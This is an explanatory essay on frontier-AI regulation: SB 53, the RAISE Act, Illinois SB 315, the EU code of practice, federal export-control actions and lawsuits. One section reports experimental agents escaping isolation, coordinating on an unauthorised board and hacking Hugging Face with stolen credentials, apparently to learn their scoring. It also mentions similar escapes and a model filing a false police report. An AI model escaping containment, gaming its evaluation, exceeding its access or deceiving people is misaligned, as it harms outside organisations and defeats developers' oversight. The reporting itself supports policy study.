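California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. The three laws require safety frameworks of the kind most leading labs already publish, and let the state penalise a lab that departs from its own. They do not set a level of safety that a model must reach. In the European Union, a voluntary code helps companies comply with a binding law.

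### How California's SB 53 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which turns a promise into a duty in five steps:

1. A developer comes under the law if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a "large frontier developer".
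2. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside testers, protects model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally.
3. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
4. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
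5. If the company departs from its own framework, misleads the public about following it, or fails to publish or report what the law requires, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The fourth step now requires the report to come out no later than the model, which removes the excuse Google had for its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

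The third step is the weak point because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework. A lab that expects to miss its own threshold can change the threshold first, provided it announces the change and gives a reason. Under this rule, Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in its February 2026 revision.

The $1 million fine per violation is also small. A lab with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 18 minutes. If it earned an extra $500 million by launching a model two months early, in breach of its framework, the state would have to prove 500 separate violations to take that gain away. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too, including incident reports, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

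SB 53 probably does more than the White House accord to help the state detect a breach. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on critical risks and take evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports through it. The accord has no such protection.

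### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had launched the model without them.

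OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone over long periods. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute would have ended with those two statements if the pledge had been voluntary, but under SB 53 a court could decide what the sentence meant and whether OpenAI had complied. The law excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for departing from the framework. A judge might still hesitate to fine a company for choosing one plausible reading of an unclear sentence, which gives labs a reason to write unclearly.

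California does not appear to have brought a case over the allegation, or any other case under SB 53.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. The RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to cut the fines by 90% and drop the ban, which was the only rule that depended on the model's risk rather than the company's paperwork. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had also passed an audit requirement at first but removed it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

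Illinois then adopted the audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, including closely matching definitions and thresholds.

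| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
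| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The Illinois dates and fines come from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The 72-hour deadline comes from Particle News, a secondary source that described the bill before Pritzker signed it. New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

Like the auditor in the White House accord, the Illinois auditor checks only whether a company follows its own rules. But a lab can't drop the Illinois audit, and it must hire an auditor every year rather than once. Until 2028, no American state will require anyone outside a lab to check whether the lab follows its framework.

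All three laws also share a political weakness. Congress could override them, and SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

### A voluntary code attached to European law

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents, but the Act gives little detail on how to do so.

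The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code as evidence that it obeys the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

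This design deals with free riders better than any of the joint pledges. A lab could avoid any new duty by refusing to sign the White House accord, but one that refuses the European code still has its duty under the law and gives up only the easier way to prove that it has met it.

The safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments with a regulator attached. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. They send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model before its release in Europe, and they usually have to bring in outside evaluators. The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

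| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese lab.

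xAI therefore accepted the part that matters most for catastrophic risk. Meta still has to obey the Act for any model it offers in Europe, though it could avoid some duties by keeping a model out of the European market. A lab is less likely to do that with its main product, because it would lose a very large number of customers.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers.

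For the lab with $30 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $900 million. If launching early is worth $500 million, the lab does better to wait once the chance of having to pay the fine exceeds about 56%. Enforcing the law that reliably would be hard for a new regulator but achievable, and the power to recall the model would also remove much of the gain from launching early.

### The attack on Hugging Face

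These laws faced their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents, which were experimental models, in what should have been an isolated environment. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later.

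SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, yet state officials said the attack did not meet its reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The statute's definitions explain why. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
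- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The last definition comes closest to covering the attack because it doesn't require an injury, but a company could dispute almost every part of that definition.

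OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, though no law required it to. A month later, in the last days of the legislative session, it asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

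The main gap in SB 53 is how much harm an incident must cause before the law covers it. An agent can break into a company, read its files and leave without hurting anyone. OpenAI's proposed definition would cover such a break-in, which is the sort of warning a regulator needs before an agent does something worse. Unreleased models, which The Next Web presents as the gap, are only part of it, because SB 53 already requires frameworks to cover internal use and its incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved.

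*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so the law first collects evidence from the companies and lets the government check it. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the government receiving the evidence, and the report lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs.

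On 18 September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the definition of an incident stays this narrow, the first summary may be very short.

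### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, relying on two much older and broader laws because SB 53 was of little use.

One such law is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) describes how the state applies each term. The alleged unlawful practice is creating a public nuisance, and the alleged unfair practice is developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The alleged fraud includes both OpenAI's public assurances about safety and the conduct of the agents, which got into other organisations' systems by impersonation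 and with stolen or false credentials. If a court accepts that the agents' conduct counts as fraud, a lab could be liable for a deception that none of its employees intended or knew about.

The other is the state's public nuisance law. Bonta argues that the break-ins interfered with the owners' use of their systems, and that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone in California with a device connected to the internet. OpenAI will probably reply that its agents entered only a limited number of systems. California courts have applied this law broadly before. They held paint companies liable for a nuisance because the companies had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers, and the companies eventually paid $305 million.

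OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The first part of this answer is true, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. But it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were false. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were already escaping. The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can settle that dispute fairly easily by looking at what OpenAI handed over.

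The order Bonta wants matters more than the fines, because a court could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, which is more than SB 53 allows. Vinyas finds the requested order somewhat underspecified. Some other states suing OpenAI have asked for more, including a halt to developing new models until outsiders verify the safeguards. That would be closer to a compulsory pause than anything in the laws written for AI. Getting such an order could take years, though, and one reader of Vinyas's post doubted that the case would have any effect in time unless the state sought a preliminary injunction.

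Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the chief executives' warnings as evidence that they know their products are dangerous. It also lists incidents at other labs, such as an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false report. Unlike Bonta, these plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

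California also has leverage over OpenAI that it lacks over most labs, including Google and Meta, because OpenAI began as a charity. This allowed the attorney general to investigate its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. He let the plan proceed in October 2025 after winning concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

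### Backing that depends on officials

The federal government has no comparable law on frontier AI, but it has intervened more forcefully than any state. In early June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Dario Amodei's June plan welcomed the order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

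On 12 June, two days after he published that plan, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is licensing in practice, whatever the order says.

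Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreign countries, and they give officials unusual freedom. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without proposing a public rule. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A lab that receives such a letter may have little choice but to obey and negotiate.

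Outsiders still can't tell what standard the government applies. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a safety principle. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and it shuts a company out of defence work.

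In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

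The government reasonably argues that an army can't rely on a supplier who might limit or withdraw a weapon in the middle of a war. It could have acted on that concern by buying from someone else. The appeals court went further and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning creates a problem for every safety pledge, because the signatories promise this kind of control. In Paris, for example, they committed to being able to stop any model in their possession.

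### Why this worries labs that want regulation

A lab that asks for a law wants to know what it must do and to see its rivals do the same. The June orders provided neither, since Anthropic had no published rule to consult in advance on what would make a model unacceptable, and the government used a request rather than an order for OpenAI's next model.

The two-company example shows how much deterrence weakens when officials also penalise careful companies. In that example, going fast was worth one point more than being careful. If officials penalise a fast company 60% of the time and never penalise a careful one, any penalty above about 1.7 points makes being careful the better choice. Now suppose they also penalise careful companies 40% of the time, because they dislike a chief executive's politics or misunderstand a model. Being careful then lowers the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage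 points, so the penalty has to exceed 5 points. If both rates are the same, no penalty is large enough, because companies would still fear the government but could not reduce their risk by being careful.

In the Pentagon case, the incentive may even have worked against safety, since Anthropic lost business because it insisted on limits. Other labs could conclude that a safety principle will lose them business if it inconveniences a powerful customer. Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei went to the White House and signed the accord. He might well have signed it anyway, but a signature is harder to regard as voluntary when the White House can do a company so much damage.

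Discretion does let officials act quickly, and respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models when Congress had passed nothing. California's carefully written definitions did not cover the first major attack by AI agents. A good law would therefore leave officials some room for judgement and limit how they use it.

### Proposed safeguards

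Amodei's plan ties any block to four named dangers and an outside assessment, so an official who wanted to punish a company for its opinions would at least need a test result as justification. That protection would be weak if the same official could choose the tester, so it matters who authorises the testers and whether they publish their methods.

OpenAI's blueprint gives the federal evaluator no power to block a release. This prevents officials from misusing such a power, but it also means the evaluator can't block a dangerous model.

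Some state and European laws already include checks on fines. In California and Illinois, the attorney general has to sue for a fine, so a judge sees the evidence before the company pays. The European Commission can fine a company directly, but it must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These procedures take time, so for an urgent danger, a law could allow an immediate block that expires after, say, 14 days unless the government gives written reasons and a court agrees to extend it.

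Even a well-designed procedure would protect the labs only if the government had to use it. The Commerce Department could still use export controls, and the Pentagon could still use its power over suppliers. Either route might be quicker than proving a case. Congress would also have to limit the use of those powers against AI models sold in the United States, which no administration is likely to welcome.
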